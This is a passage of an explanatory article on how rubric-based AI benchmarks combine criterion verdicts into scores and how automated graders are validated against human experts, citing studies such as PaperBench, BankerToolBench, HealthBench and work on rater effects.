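score = 100 × (requirements passed − guardrails violated) / requirements that apply

Negative scores become 0. If the text fails any critical criterion, for instance by giving an unsafe instruction, its score cannot exceed 60. A text that passes 18 of 20 requirements but has one critical failure therefore drops from 90 to 60. It ties with a text that passes only 12 and also has a critical failure, although a maintainer would much rather receive the first.

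Liu and colleagues set the cap of 60 as a policy, without estimating it from how long maintainers need to repair a text or which texts maintainers accept. The cap has probably had a modest effect so far. On tasks where an agent was right to edit, each of the seven agents had a median score of 50 or less, so the cap did not change the scores of at least half of its texts. As agents improve and more of their texts would otherwise score above 60, the ranking will depend more on the cap.

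### Trees and fixed categories

PaperBench arranges each rubric as a tree so that splitting a part into more requirements does not give it more weight. The root is the whole task of reproducing the paper, the nodes directly below it are the paper's main contributions, and these split into smaller requirements. The grader marks only the leaves, the requirements that are not split further, as pass or fail. There are 8,316 leaves across the 20 papers. Every other node's score is the weighted mean of the scores directly below it, and the root's score is the response score.

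Suppose a paper has a major contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. The major one splits into two equally weighted end points and the minor one into ten. Each major end point is then worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 of the response score, and each minor one 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.025. An agent that reproduces only the minor contribution scores 0.25. If all 12 end points were in a flat list with equal weights, the same agent would score 10/12, or 0.83.

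The people who write such a tree only have to compare neighbours, which is easier than ranking hundreds of requirements at once. However, nobody directly sets the weight of an end point in the overall score, so an essential requirement deep inside a crowded branch may count for almost nothing. Multiplying the shares along each path, as in the example, would show the writers how much each requirement counts.

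Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, fix the weights of whole categories instead. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. The benchmark uses one list of 129 criteria for all 101 tasks, of which 93 criteria apply to every task and 36 only where relevant. For example, the requirement that a single cell should control all the dates applies only to spreadsheets with a time component. Each task has 105 to 126 criteria in 12 categories. Each category's weight is the same in every task, so when fewer of its criteria apply, the remaining ones count for more.

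Using the same criteria for every task keeps the meaning of a score stable across very different tasks, which separate rubrics can't guarantee. This works for spreadsheets because good ones have a lot in common, whatever they calculate. A medical benchmark could also share criteria about tone across its tasks, but it could hardly share criteria about the facts each patient needs.

Many of the shared criteria concern structure and format, and the agent's starting file already meets a good number of them. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an agent could return this file unchanged and score around 50%. The empty insulin answer raised the same problem. A reader who takes 0 as the bottom of the scale will badly overestimate a model that scores 70%.

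### Counting only answers that meet everything

A spreadsheet that meets 90% of the criteria can still be useless to an employer because of the 10% it misses. A benchmark can therefore report the share of answers that meet every criterion, so that meeting some criteria can't make up for failing others. This measure is very strict when rubrics are long. A model that has a 95% chance of meeting each of 150 criteria scores 95% on average, but if its failures are independent, only about one answer in 2,200 meets all 150.

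Grader errors make a strict rule harsher. On MBABench-2.0, the automated grader wrongly reported a violation on 1.82% of the criteria that human experts considered met. It judges up to 109 criteria per spreadsheet, and a flawless spreadsheet with 109 criteria would receive no false violations only 0.9818¹⁰⁹, or about 14%, of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore tolerate a few violations. A spreadsheet must still get all its final calculations right, but it may violate one criterion of the highest importance, two of the next level, three of the third and two of the lowest. By their calculation, a perfect spreadsheet passes this rule 94.6% of the time. Because the grader also misses real violations, some flawed spreadsheets pass too.

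Average scores and the share of tasks passed give very different impressions of the same agents. Claude Code, running Fable 5.1 at its highest reasoning effort, averaged 90.1, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, found a strict pass/fail rule too coarse to compare models. Their 100 tasks come from the work of junior investment bankers, and each rubric has an average of 150 criteria, worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points each. A response's score is the percentage of points it earns. Average scores for the nine models ranged from about 29% to 58%. When a pass required meeting every 10-point criterion, GPT-5.4 passed 2% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none, and the other seven models passed 1% each.

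The researchers then looked for a score that would mark work as acceptable. Bankers gave 172 ratings to work by two of the models, and the researchers counted work as acceptable if it needed at most light edits. Work that scored at least 80 was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work that scored less. Work that one banker had accepted was 3.68 times as likely to be accepted by a second banker. The researchers chose 80 because it gave the best result on these same ratings, so 3.35 probably overstates how well the threshold would work on new ratings. A threshold tied to bankers' judgements is still easier to defend than a round number chosen without them. With this threshold, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks.

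A benchmark can report both the average score and the share of acceptable answers. The average is better for comparing models, especially weak ones, because it reflects partial progress. The share of acceptable answers is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

### Averaging over different kinds of task

A plain average over tasks works if all the tasks require the same kind of work. In *DOGBENCH*, 82 of the 117 tasks in the main test need new documentation, and on the other 35 the right response is to change nothing. An agent that never edits anything would get full marks on those 35.

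Liu and colleagues first compute *D*, the average quality on the tasks that need an edit, and *N*, the percentage of the other tasks that the agent rightly leaves alone. They combine the two with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

benchmark score = 2 × *D* × *N* / (*D* + *N*)

An agent that never edits has *D* = 0 and *N* = 100, so it scores 0, while a plain average of *D* and *N* would give it 50. The benchmark score also doesn't depend on how many tasks of each kind the researchers collected.

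The choice of mean changes the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest *D*, at 44.1, but correctly made no edit on only 48.6% of the tasks that needed none. The harmonic mean of *D* and *N* puts it second with 46.2, just behind Qwen3.8 Max. With a plain average, GLM 5.2 would lead with 56.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be fifth with about 46. Both rankings are valid, but the harmonic mean is the better choice for a team that needs an agent to do both jobs. If a team's staff already decide what needs editing, *D* alone is the better measure.

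### Verdicts, probabilities and raw scores

All these formulas start from a verdict of "met" or "not met". A grader that exposes its probabilities gives more detail, which is commonly used in three ways. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared them in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, mainly for training models. Their raw score for a criterion is the logarithm of the probability that the grader answers "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability that it answers "no". The score is positive if "yes" is more likely, and it has no upper or lower limit.

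- In linear combination, the program averages the raw scores.
- In thresholded combination, it turns each raw score into 1 if it is at least 0 and into 0 otherwise, then averages.
- In probability-based combination, it converts each raw score into the probability of "yes", then averages.

The three methods can disagree even if every verdict is correct. Suppose a grader is very confident on one criterion, with raw scores of 10 or −10, and much less confident on two others, with raw scores of 2 or −2. Answer X meets only the first criterion, and answer Y meets only the other two.

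| | Raw scores | Linear | Thresholded | Probability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 10, −2, −2 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Answer Y | −10, 2, 2 | −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Linear combination prefers X, although Y meets twice as many criteria and all three have equal weight. Fan and colleagues trace this to what they call reward gain imbalance. A criterion's gain is

gain = average grader score if the criterion is met − average grader score if it is not met

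In the example, the gain is 20 for the first criterion and 4 for the others. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, so here the first criterion counts five times as much as each of the others.

Thresholding helps but doesn't give criteria equal influence, because graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader returns "met" for 95% of the answers that meet a criterion and for 5% of those that don't. The gain is the difference, 0.90. For a vaguer criterion, the rates might be 75% and 45%, a gain of 0.30. The clear criterion then has three times as much influence on the average score as the vague one, even if the rubric weights them equally. In tests with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gains of thresholded scores averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so large differences were common. If clear criteria tend to concern facts and vague ones insight, a benchmark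 with equal weights will mostly measure facts.

Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal made rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the correct labels, which a benchmark would not normally have. The share of answer groups that linear combination ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Unequal gains help if the better answer happens to meet the high-gain criteria, and hurt if the worse one does. With Mistral-7B, linear combination ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly in the first case and 86.4% in the second.

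Their own method limits how far any single raw score can pull the average, by clipping all the scores to a range estimated from the group of answers under comparison. These are the shares of pairs that each method ordered correctly on the first dataset:

| Grader | Linear | Thresholded | Probability-based | Clipped raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.9% | 97.0% |

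Thresholding does poorly in this test largely because it produces many ties, which count as errors here. Like tied ratings, these ties do little harm to a benchmark's averages. A clipping range that depends on the other answers in the group would be awkward for a benchmark, because a model's score could change when another model is added. Plain verdicts remain a sensible choice for most benchmarks, provided the team knows which criteria its grader is close to guessing on.

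### Whether weights matter

The gap between two models' scores is a sum over the criteria. Each criterion contributes its weight multiplied by the difference in how often the two models meet it. If one model does at least as well as the other on every criterion, it cannot score lower under any positive weights.

Suppose model X meets 70% of the essential criteria and 50% of the minor ones, while model Y meets 60% and 65%. X leads if the essential criteria carry more than 60% of the total weight, and Y leads if they carry less. This assumes there are no caps or clipping.

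On a large benchmark, good models tend to be better at most things, so changing the weights should have little effect on the ranking. Lau and colleagues tested this by recalculating their ranking of nine models. They replaced the original weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal weights, with 1, 2, 4 and 6, and with 1, 9, 25 and 100. They also tripled the weight of each of their six categories in turn. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It never fell below 0.944. Nine models form 36 pairs, and 35/36 − 1/36 = 0.944, so at most one pair changed places in any reweighting. When they reweighted the categories, that pair was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, whose original scores were 53.6 and 53.2.

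This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights, but the scores still might, because a different set of weights could move many answers above or below the threshold of 80. GPT-5.4 was best overall, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on readiness for clients and on risk and compliance. Tripling the weight of either category did not put Claude first, but a bank that cared only about one of them would have chosen Claude.

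Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, asked whether weighting helps a grader pick the better of two answers. Using criteria from HealthBench and *RubricBench*, they kept the verdicts fixed and varied how they combined them. With a flat list of weighted criteria, one grader picked the better answer in 73.2% of pairs and another in 73.0%. Arranging the criteria in a tree, reducing the weight of criteria that overlap statistically, or doing both changed these figures by −1.7 to +0.3 percentage points.

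Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how they are combined. But even the flat list used weights, because a model had rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The experiment therefore shows that more elaborate schemes add little once the criteria have rough weights, not that equal weights are good enough.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares weighted criteria with equally weighted ones and gives two examples of how equal weights fail. In the first, a user asks for the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it meets more criteria and wins. In the second, the question is about longer hours. One answer explains the benefits and drawbacks, but it loses to a less informative answer whose single recommendation satisfies three overlapping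 criteria.

Their method asks a model which of two criteria matters more for the question, and repeats this for every pair. The model compares each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever criterion comes first. The method then calculates the weights that best fit the comparisons. If correctness beats both the heading and the closing, which tie with each other, and each win counts as a ratio of 3 to 1, the weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of the others. The correct answer then scores 0.6, and the answer that has only the heading and the closing scores 0.4.

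On six sets of paired answers, this method chose the human-preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. On *RubricBench*, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once was less reliable, and on two of the six sets it did slightly worse than equal weights. Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their method separately for each set, which may have inflated its results a little. Some of the gain may also come from breaking the ties that equal weights often produce. The method needs many model calls for long rubrics, since comparing every pair of 150 criteria in both orders takes 22,350 calls for a single task.

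Weights often decide the winner in a single comparison with a handful of criteria, because one answer can easily be right while the other is better presented. Over 100 tasks with 150 criteria each, such cases mostly cancel out, unless one model's answers are consistently better presented but weaker in substance.

Dropping a whole type of criterion is also riskier than adjusting its weight. PaperBench has a cheaper version that keeps only the criteria about the written code and drops those about whether it runs and reproduces the results. Starace and colleagues report that, for one model, o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Writing plausible code and getting it to work are different enough skills that a score for one is a poor substitute for the other.

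A team can test its own weights on the stored verdicts without running the grader again. It can recalculate the ranking with equal weights, with much steeper ones, and with each category on its own. If two models change places, the most useful thing to publish is the weight at which they do so. In the example of models X and Y, this happens when the essential criteria carry 60% of the weight, so readers who would give those criteria more or less weight can see which model suits them.

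## Testing the grader against human experts

Every formula for combining verdicts depends on the verdicts being right. If the grader marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it, changing the weights won't correct the score. To find out how often this happens, a team needs subject experts to apply the same criteria to the same answers.

### Setting up the test

The answers in the test should resemble those the grader will judge on the benchmark. They should come from several models, both weak and strong, and cover every type of task. Otherwise the test can miss errors that distort the ranking. For example, the grader might score most models accurately but give overly high scores to one whose answers always sound confident.

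Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested their grader on three laboratory cases for each of 53 medical conditions. These cases cover the subject well, but all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the benchmark compares ten models. The researchers also didn't test the grader on the benchmark's standardised scenarios, which account for 48.9% of the points.

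At least two experts then judge every criterion separately, without seeing each other's verdicts, the grader's verdicts or the name of the model. It helps if they didn't write the rubric, because the people who wrote it know what they meant by a vague phrase, while the grader has only the text. Zhao and colleagues used three physicians who hadn't helped write their rubric. Experts who disagree can discuss the case and settle on a final verdict, but the team should also keep the original verdicts, since they are the only record of how much the experts differed.

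The answers that both people and the grader have judged form a calibration set. The team splits this set in two, using one part to improve the grader's prompt and saving the other to test the grader. All answers to the same question belong in the same part, or the team may tune the prompt on a question and then test the grader on it.

Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, collected 40 projects by university students, which two people had marked out of 45. They adjusted their automated grader's prompt on a training portion of the projects, then tested the grader on all 40. They report that its total came within 10% of the human mark. Because the test included the training projects, this result probably slightly overstates the grader's accuracy.

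The last step before the test is to write down an acceptance rule, which names the statistic, the lowest acceptable value and what happens if the grader doesn't reach it. Without a rule, a team that tries several graders and statistics will usually find a combination that looks good. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) fixed their rule before comparing nine grader set-ups for a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations.

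### What 100 verdicts can show

Suppose an expert and a grader have each given 100 verdicts on the same answers and criteria:

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | 70 | 15 |
| **Grader: not met** | 5 | 10 |

The simplest statistic is agreement, the share of verdicts that match, which here is (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. This is only slightly above the 0.75 that a grader would reach by returning "met" every time, because the expert marked 75 of the 100 criteria as met.

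Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The expert chose "met" 75% of the time and the grader 85% of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would choose "met" in 75% × 85% = 63.75% of cases and "not met" in 25% × 15% = 3.75% of cases, so they would agree 67.5% of the time.

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.38

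The grader has therefore achieved 38% of the possible improvement over chance.

Macro-F1 gives both kinds of verdict equal importance, however rare one of them is. For each kind,

F1 = 2 × verdicts of this kind by both / (2 × verdicts of this kind by both + all disagreements)

The F1 score is 140 / (140 + 20) = 0.875 for "met" and 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.50 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.69.

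Sensitivity is the share of criteria the expert marked as met that the grader also marked as met, which is 70/75 = 0.93. Specificity is the share of criteria the expert marked as not met that the grader also marked as not met, which is 10/25 = 0.40. The grader therefore marked as met 60% of the criteria that the expert had marked as not met.

Two other graders help show what each statistic leaves out. One always returns "met". The other makes as many errors as the original grader, but with the counts of the two error types swapped, so 5 criteria are met only according to the grader and 15 only according to the expert.

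| | Grader in the example | Always "met" | Errors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The grader that always returns "met" scores poorly on kappa and macro-F1, but its agreement barely reflects the problem. None of the three metrics distinguishes the first grader, which is too lenient, from the last, which is too strict. With equal weights, the first would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.85 and the last would lower it from 0.85 to 0.75. Sensitivity and specificity differ between these two graders, and a team can also use them to correct a benchmark score.

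A real grader's errors can be mostly in one direction. In Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors raised the score.

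Either sensitivity or specificity is often estimated from very few verdicts. In the example, specificity comes from 25 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.59. The interval would be wider if several of those cases came from the same answer, because they would be less independent. When models meet most criteria, a team has to seek out more failures and add them to the test.

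Kappa changes with the share of criteria that the expert marks as met, even if the grader stays the same. A grader that is right 90% of the time on both met and unmet criteria has a kappa of 0.80 if the expert marks half of the criteria as met, but only 0.59 if the expert marks 90% of them as met. Kappas from benchmarks with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

Accurate verdicts don't guarantee accurate response scores. In the test by Hisada and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly the same balanced F1 (0.851 and 0.850), a measure that, like macro-F1, counts both kinds of verdict. Yet Qwen's response scores differed from the physicians' by 0.144 on average, and Claude's by 0.187. Within an answer, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an error on a heavily weighted criterion changes the score more. Both the verdicts and the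 scores are therefore worth testing.

### Ordered scores

For a criterion with several levels, a grader that misses by one level is better than one that misses by three. Weighted kappa takes this into account, usually by squaring the distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between expert and grader) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

In a hypothetical example, an expert scores 120 answers and puts 40 at each of the levels 0, 1 and 2. Two graders also use each level 40 times, and each matches the expert on 80 answers, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.50. The first grader's 40 errors are all one level off. The second grader's are all two levels off, so it gives 0 where the expert gave 2, or 2 where the expert gave 0. The average squared distance from the expert's level is 0.33 for the first grader and 1.33 for the second. Chance would also give 1.33, so the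 weighted kappas are 0.75 for the first grader and 0 for the second.

For response scores, which can take many values, a common choice is the intraclass correlation, the measure of reliability in Lin's experiment:

intraclass correlation = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

The middle term in the denominator distinguishes it from an ordinary correlation. Hughes and Alexander had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mark all 40 student projects. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.85, but the graders were not interchangeable, because Claude's marks averaged 25.4 out of 45 and GPT-5.2's averaged 20.3. Whatever the human markers' average was, at least one grader's average must differ from it by 2.5 points or more.

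Such a gap can lower the intraclass correlation. In a hypothetical example, if the variance is 36 between projects and 6 for unexplained disagreement, a constant gap of five points between two graders adds about 12.5 to the total variance. The intraclass correlation is then 36/54.5, or 0.66. Some versions of the correlation leave out the variance between graders, which gives 36/42, or 0.86, so a report should state which version it uses.

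A constant gap between the grader's scores and the experts' scores is a difference in severity. It doesn't change the ranking if one grader marks every model, but it does matter when there is a pass mark. Hughes and Alexander compare models using a threshold of 36 points, the border between a B+ and an A− for students, and a five-point gap can easily move a project across it.

### Experts' agreement with each other

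None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. Starace and colleagues tested candidate graders for PaperBench on JudgeEval, a separate set of human-graded attempts to reproduce papers. Their chosen grader, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83. Whether that is good depends on how a second expert would have scored on the same attempts. If the expert would have scored 0.80, the grader is as good a substitute as anyone could expect, but if the expert would have scored 0.95, the grader is making many avoidable errors.

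A grader's agreement with experts is best judged against the experts' agreement with each other, which shows how far the criteria determine the verdict. When two experts disagree, the grader has to contradict at least one of them. A grader that agrees with the experts much less than they agree with each other has its own faults. Low agreement among the experts suggests a problem with the criteria or with the experts themselves.

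Comparing a grader fairly with experts is difficult. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged each answer separately. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. Physicians among the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and settled the final verdicts. Against these, all nine graders had an F1 between 0.795 and 0.851, higher than the 0.756 between the two physicians.

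But this compares the graders with a settled verdict and the physicians with each other, which is a harder standard for the physicians. If two physicians are each right 86% of the time and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76 of the time. A grader that is right 85% of the time would score above that figure despite being slightly less accurate than either physician.

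Hisada and colleagues also report how well the two physicians' own verdicts matched the final ones, with F1 values of 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader's. Unlike the previous comparison, this one favours the physicians, because the final verdicts were largely their own. A fair estimate of the gap between grader and physicians probably lies between the two results, and a third physician who had no part in the final verdicts would have helped to establish it.

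*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers used OpenAI's meta-evaluation set for HealthBench, which is designed for testing graders and contains physicians' verdicts on 29,511 cases, each judged by two to five physicians. They scored their grader, Gemma-4-31B, against the individual physicians' verdicts, and each physician against the others who had judged the same case. The grader had a macro-F1 of 0.698 and the physicians 0.672.

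Each physician sometimes makes a mistake or reads a criterion in an unusual way, so a grader that sticks to the most common reading will match a randomly chosen physician more often than another physician does. On these cases, Gemma was at least as good a substitute for one physician as another physician would have been. This doesn't show that Gemma is a better judge of medicine, since the physicians' verdicts were the only standard. If most physicians made the same mistake, a grader would score higher by making it too.

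A good result also applies only to the type of criterion tested. The meta-evaluation covers HealthBench's consensus criteria, 34 general requirements that apply to many conversations, but most of the benchmark's criteria belong to a single conversation. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma to grade answers by the model gpt-oss-120b, the score on the full benchmark was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On the consensus criteria alone, it was 6.4 points lower. Some of these differences could come from the two sets of answers being different. But a third grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave the same answers 69.3, compared with Gemma's 59.9, so the choice of grader alone can change the score by that much. The researchers therefore compare models only on scores from the same grader.

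A grader can do well on average and still be worse than people on some criteria. Measured against the majority of three physicians, the grader of Zhao and colleagues had a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861. The physicians averaged a macro-F1 of 0.904 when the researchers compared each of them with the other two, with a fourth physician breaking ties. For detecting critical errors, however, the grader scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. The grader's interval, from 0.825 to 0.970, is too wide to show that it is worse. But the benchmark gives no points for any case in which the grader finds a safety-critical error, so wrong verdicts on this criterion affect the score most.

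The grader scored 0.848 at judging whether an answer applied medical evidence correctly, and the physicians scored 0.801. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this as an advantage of automated grading, because the physicians agreed least on those criteria. Their disagreement makes the reference less reliable, so it is hard to say whether the grader or the physicians were right.

### Disputed cases

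Removing the cases on which experts disagree can raise a grader's measured agreement with them. In a large set of paired medical answers used by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, clinicians had chosen the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. Two or more clinicians had reviewed 1,325 of the pairs, and they were unanimous on 576. Gemma's choices agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.595 on the unanimous pairs, but its kappa with the most common choice was only 0.361 on all 1,325.

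The lower figure describes the whole task better, and it is not as poor as it looks, because an individual clinician agreed with the others at a kappa of 0.309 by the same measure. The unanimous pairs don't allow this comparison, since the clinicians agree on them by definition. A team can report both figures, but it should not present the higher one as the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers.

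Including the disputed pairs also let the researchers compare the grader with clinicians for each model. Gemma agreed better with the most common choice than a clinician did for six of the eight models in the pairs, but worse for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those two results may be due to chance, since each model had only about 140 pairs, but a grader that does misjudge one model's answers more often than another's can rank the models in the wrong order.

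A sound acceptance rule therefore has several conditions. A team might require that the grader's average agreement with individual experts be no more than 0.02 below the experts' agreement with each other, that its specificity on safety criteria be at least 0.90, and that its average error be about the same for every model. These thresholds are a matter of judgement and depend on the benchmark's purpose. A grader is less likely to pass by luck on a small test if the team applies them to the unfavourable end of each confidence interval.

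### Letting experts mark every reasonable verdict

These comparisons still assume that each expert has one verdict to give. An expert may instead find more than one verdict reasonable, which is called rating indeterminacy. In that case, a test that forces a single choice can lead to choosing the wrong grader. Guerdan and colleagues explain that this happens because people and models choose differently between verdicts they consider equally defensible.

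In a hypothetical example, experts and two graders check 100 online comments for toxicity. For 60 comments, they all agree on the only reasonable verdict. The experts find either verdict reasonable for the other 40, but always pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Grader A also finds both verdicts reasonable for those 40, but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. Grader B misses the ambiguity and considers only "not toxic" reasonable. In a forced-choice test, A agrees with the experts on 60 comments and B agrees on all 100.

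If everyone can mark every verdict they find reasonable, A matches the experts on all 100 comments and B on only 60. A children's site that wants to remove any comment people could reasonably call toxic should choose A, but the forced-choice test would have led it to choose B.

To score such a test, the team calculates the share of experts who accept each possible verdict. It then runs the grader several times, calculates the share of runs that accept each verdict, and adds up the squared differences between the experts' shares and the grader's. If 50% of experts accept "toxic" and 80% accept "not toxic" for a comment, while the grader accepts them in 40% and 90% of its runs, the error for that comment is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The grader with the lowest average error matches the experts best.

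Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most closely with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight models. When people could accept both verdicts and the models were ranked by how consistently they filtered the same comments as people, Mistral Small came first and Claude was 30% less consistent.

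That loss depends on an assumption about how often people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The original datasets contain only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of rates. Claude is the best choice for the toxicity task if the rate is zero, and Mistral Small is the best if it is at least 30%. The researchers could measure this rate for five of the models, and it ranged from 4% to 44%. A rate of 30% among people is therefore plausible, but it hasn't been measured.

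Asking experts for every reasonable verdict takes them more effort. Guerdan and colleagues found that a team with existing forced choices can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample, 100 items in their experiments, and use it to estimate the rest. This worked almost as well as having the full ratings. For a yes-or-no criterion, adding a "maybe" option is enough. In the table of 100 verdicts, the expert might have chosen "maybe" for 12 of the 20 disagreements, which would leave eight clear errors by the grader.

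### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Because expert verdicts are expensive, some teams use statistics that don't require them. Zhu shows that three of the ones used in educational testing are easy to mistake for a measure of the grader.

The first is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which measures whether the criteria in a rubric tend to rank the answers in the same way. For *K* yes-or-no criteria,

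KR-20 = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single criteria / variance of the total scores)

If half of the answers meet each of ten criteria, each criterion has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and these variances sum to 2.5. If the answers are all about equally good and the criteria are unrelated, the total scores also have a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is 0. If the answers range from poor to excellent, the total scores might have a variance of 5, which gives a KR-20 of 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/5) = 0.56. The grader could be perfect in both cases, because the difference comes from the answers.

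Zhu tested this on the short science answers, which he had built from known claims so that the right verdicts were certain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The 0.52 therefore does not measure the grader's reliability, since a grader that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

The near match was partly a coincidence. Random errors at Claude's rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered on certain questions and answers, which raised it again. In Zhu's simulations, with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader with twice the error rate could get nearly the same coefficient (0.457 instead of 0.451) on a more varied set of answers.

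The other two statistics concern pass marks. When the pass mark was between four and seven of the ten claims, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, which compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with and without measurement error, was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even when calculated from the correct verdicts, it was no higher than 0.68, so it can't be the probability of a correct decision.

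Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates the probability that the decision based on them would match the one based on the whole list. Even the correct verdicts scored only 0.75 to 0.85, because ten claims are a small sample. This estimate is useful when designing a rubric, but it doesn't measure the grader's mistakes.

In all three cases, a single grader with a single prompt produced every verdict. The data vary across answers and criteria but not across graders, so no formula can separate the grader's contribution from the rest. To isolate it, a team needs either correct verdicts for comparison, or verdicts on the same answers from several graders or prompt wordings.

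But varying the prompt doesn't remove the influence of the answers. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues, who did vary it, for concluding that a model isn't capable of grading if its reliability is below 0.7. The coefficient Choi and colleagues used, like the intraclass correlation, also rises when the answers differ more in quality. In the earlier example, if the variance between projects had been 9 instead of 36, the intraclass correlation without the grader term would have been 0.60 instead of 0.86, with no change in either grader.

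Zhu recommends calculating each such coefficient twice, from the grader's verdicts and from the correct ones, and publishing how much the answers vary in quality. A team with experts' verdicts on only some of its answers can do this for those answers. It should also report false acceptances and false rejections for each criterion, which are more useful for improving the grader than any single coefficient. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of Claude's 85 errors, so those five would be the first to rewrite.

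## Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Averaging ratings assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, which is often untrue. A scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the numbers don't show by how much. An average needs an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

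*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints a rubric with this problem, which OpenAI used for summaries of news articles. On its accuracy scale from 1 to 7, a summary gets a 4 if it makes a substantial claim that the article doesn't support, a 5 if it makes a tiny one, and a 7 if it makes none. Reducing a substantial unsupported claim to a tiny one therefore adds one point, while removing the tiny one adds two.

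An average score also depends on how severe the rater is, whether the rater is a person or an automated grader. For example, if a strict rater gives model X's answers 3 on average and a lenient rater gives model Y's answers 4, Y leads by a full point even if the two models are equally good. If both raters had rated every answer, their severity would have affected X and Y alike, but people rarely have time for that.

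### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners have a statistical tool for both problems, the many-facet Rasch model. It extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and Eckes (2009), in *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, introduced it to language examiners in a supplement published by the Council of Europe. For any two neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4, the model assumes that

log(probability of the higher rating / probability of the lower rating) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

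The left side is the log-odds of the higher rating. It is 0 when the two ratings are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. The four terms on the right are all measured in logits.

- **Quality** belongs to the answer and is what the team wants to know.
- **Severity** belongs to the rater. A stricter rater has a higher value, which makes the higher rating less likely for every answer.
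- **Difficulty** belongs to the criterion. A high rating for insight may be harder to get than a high rating for grammar.
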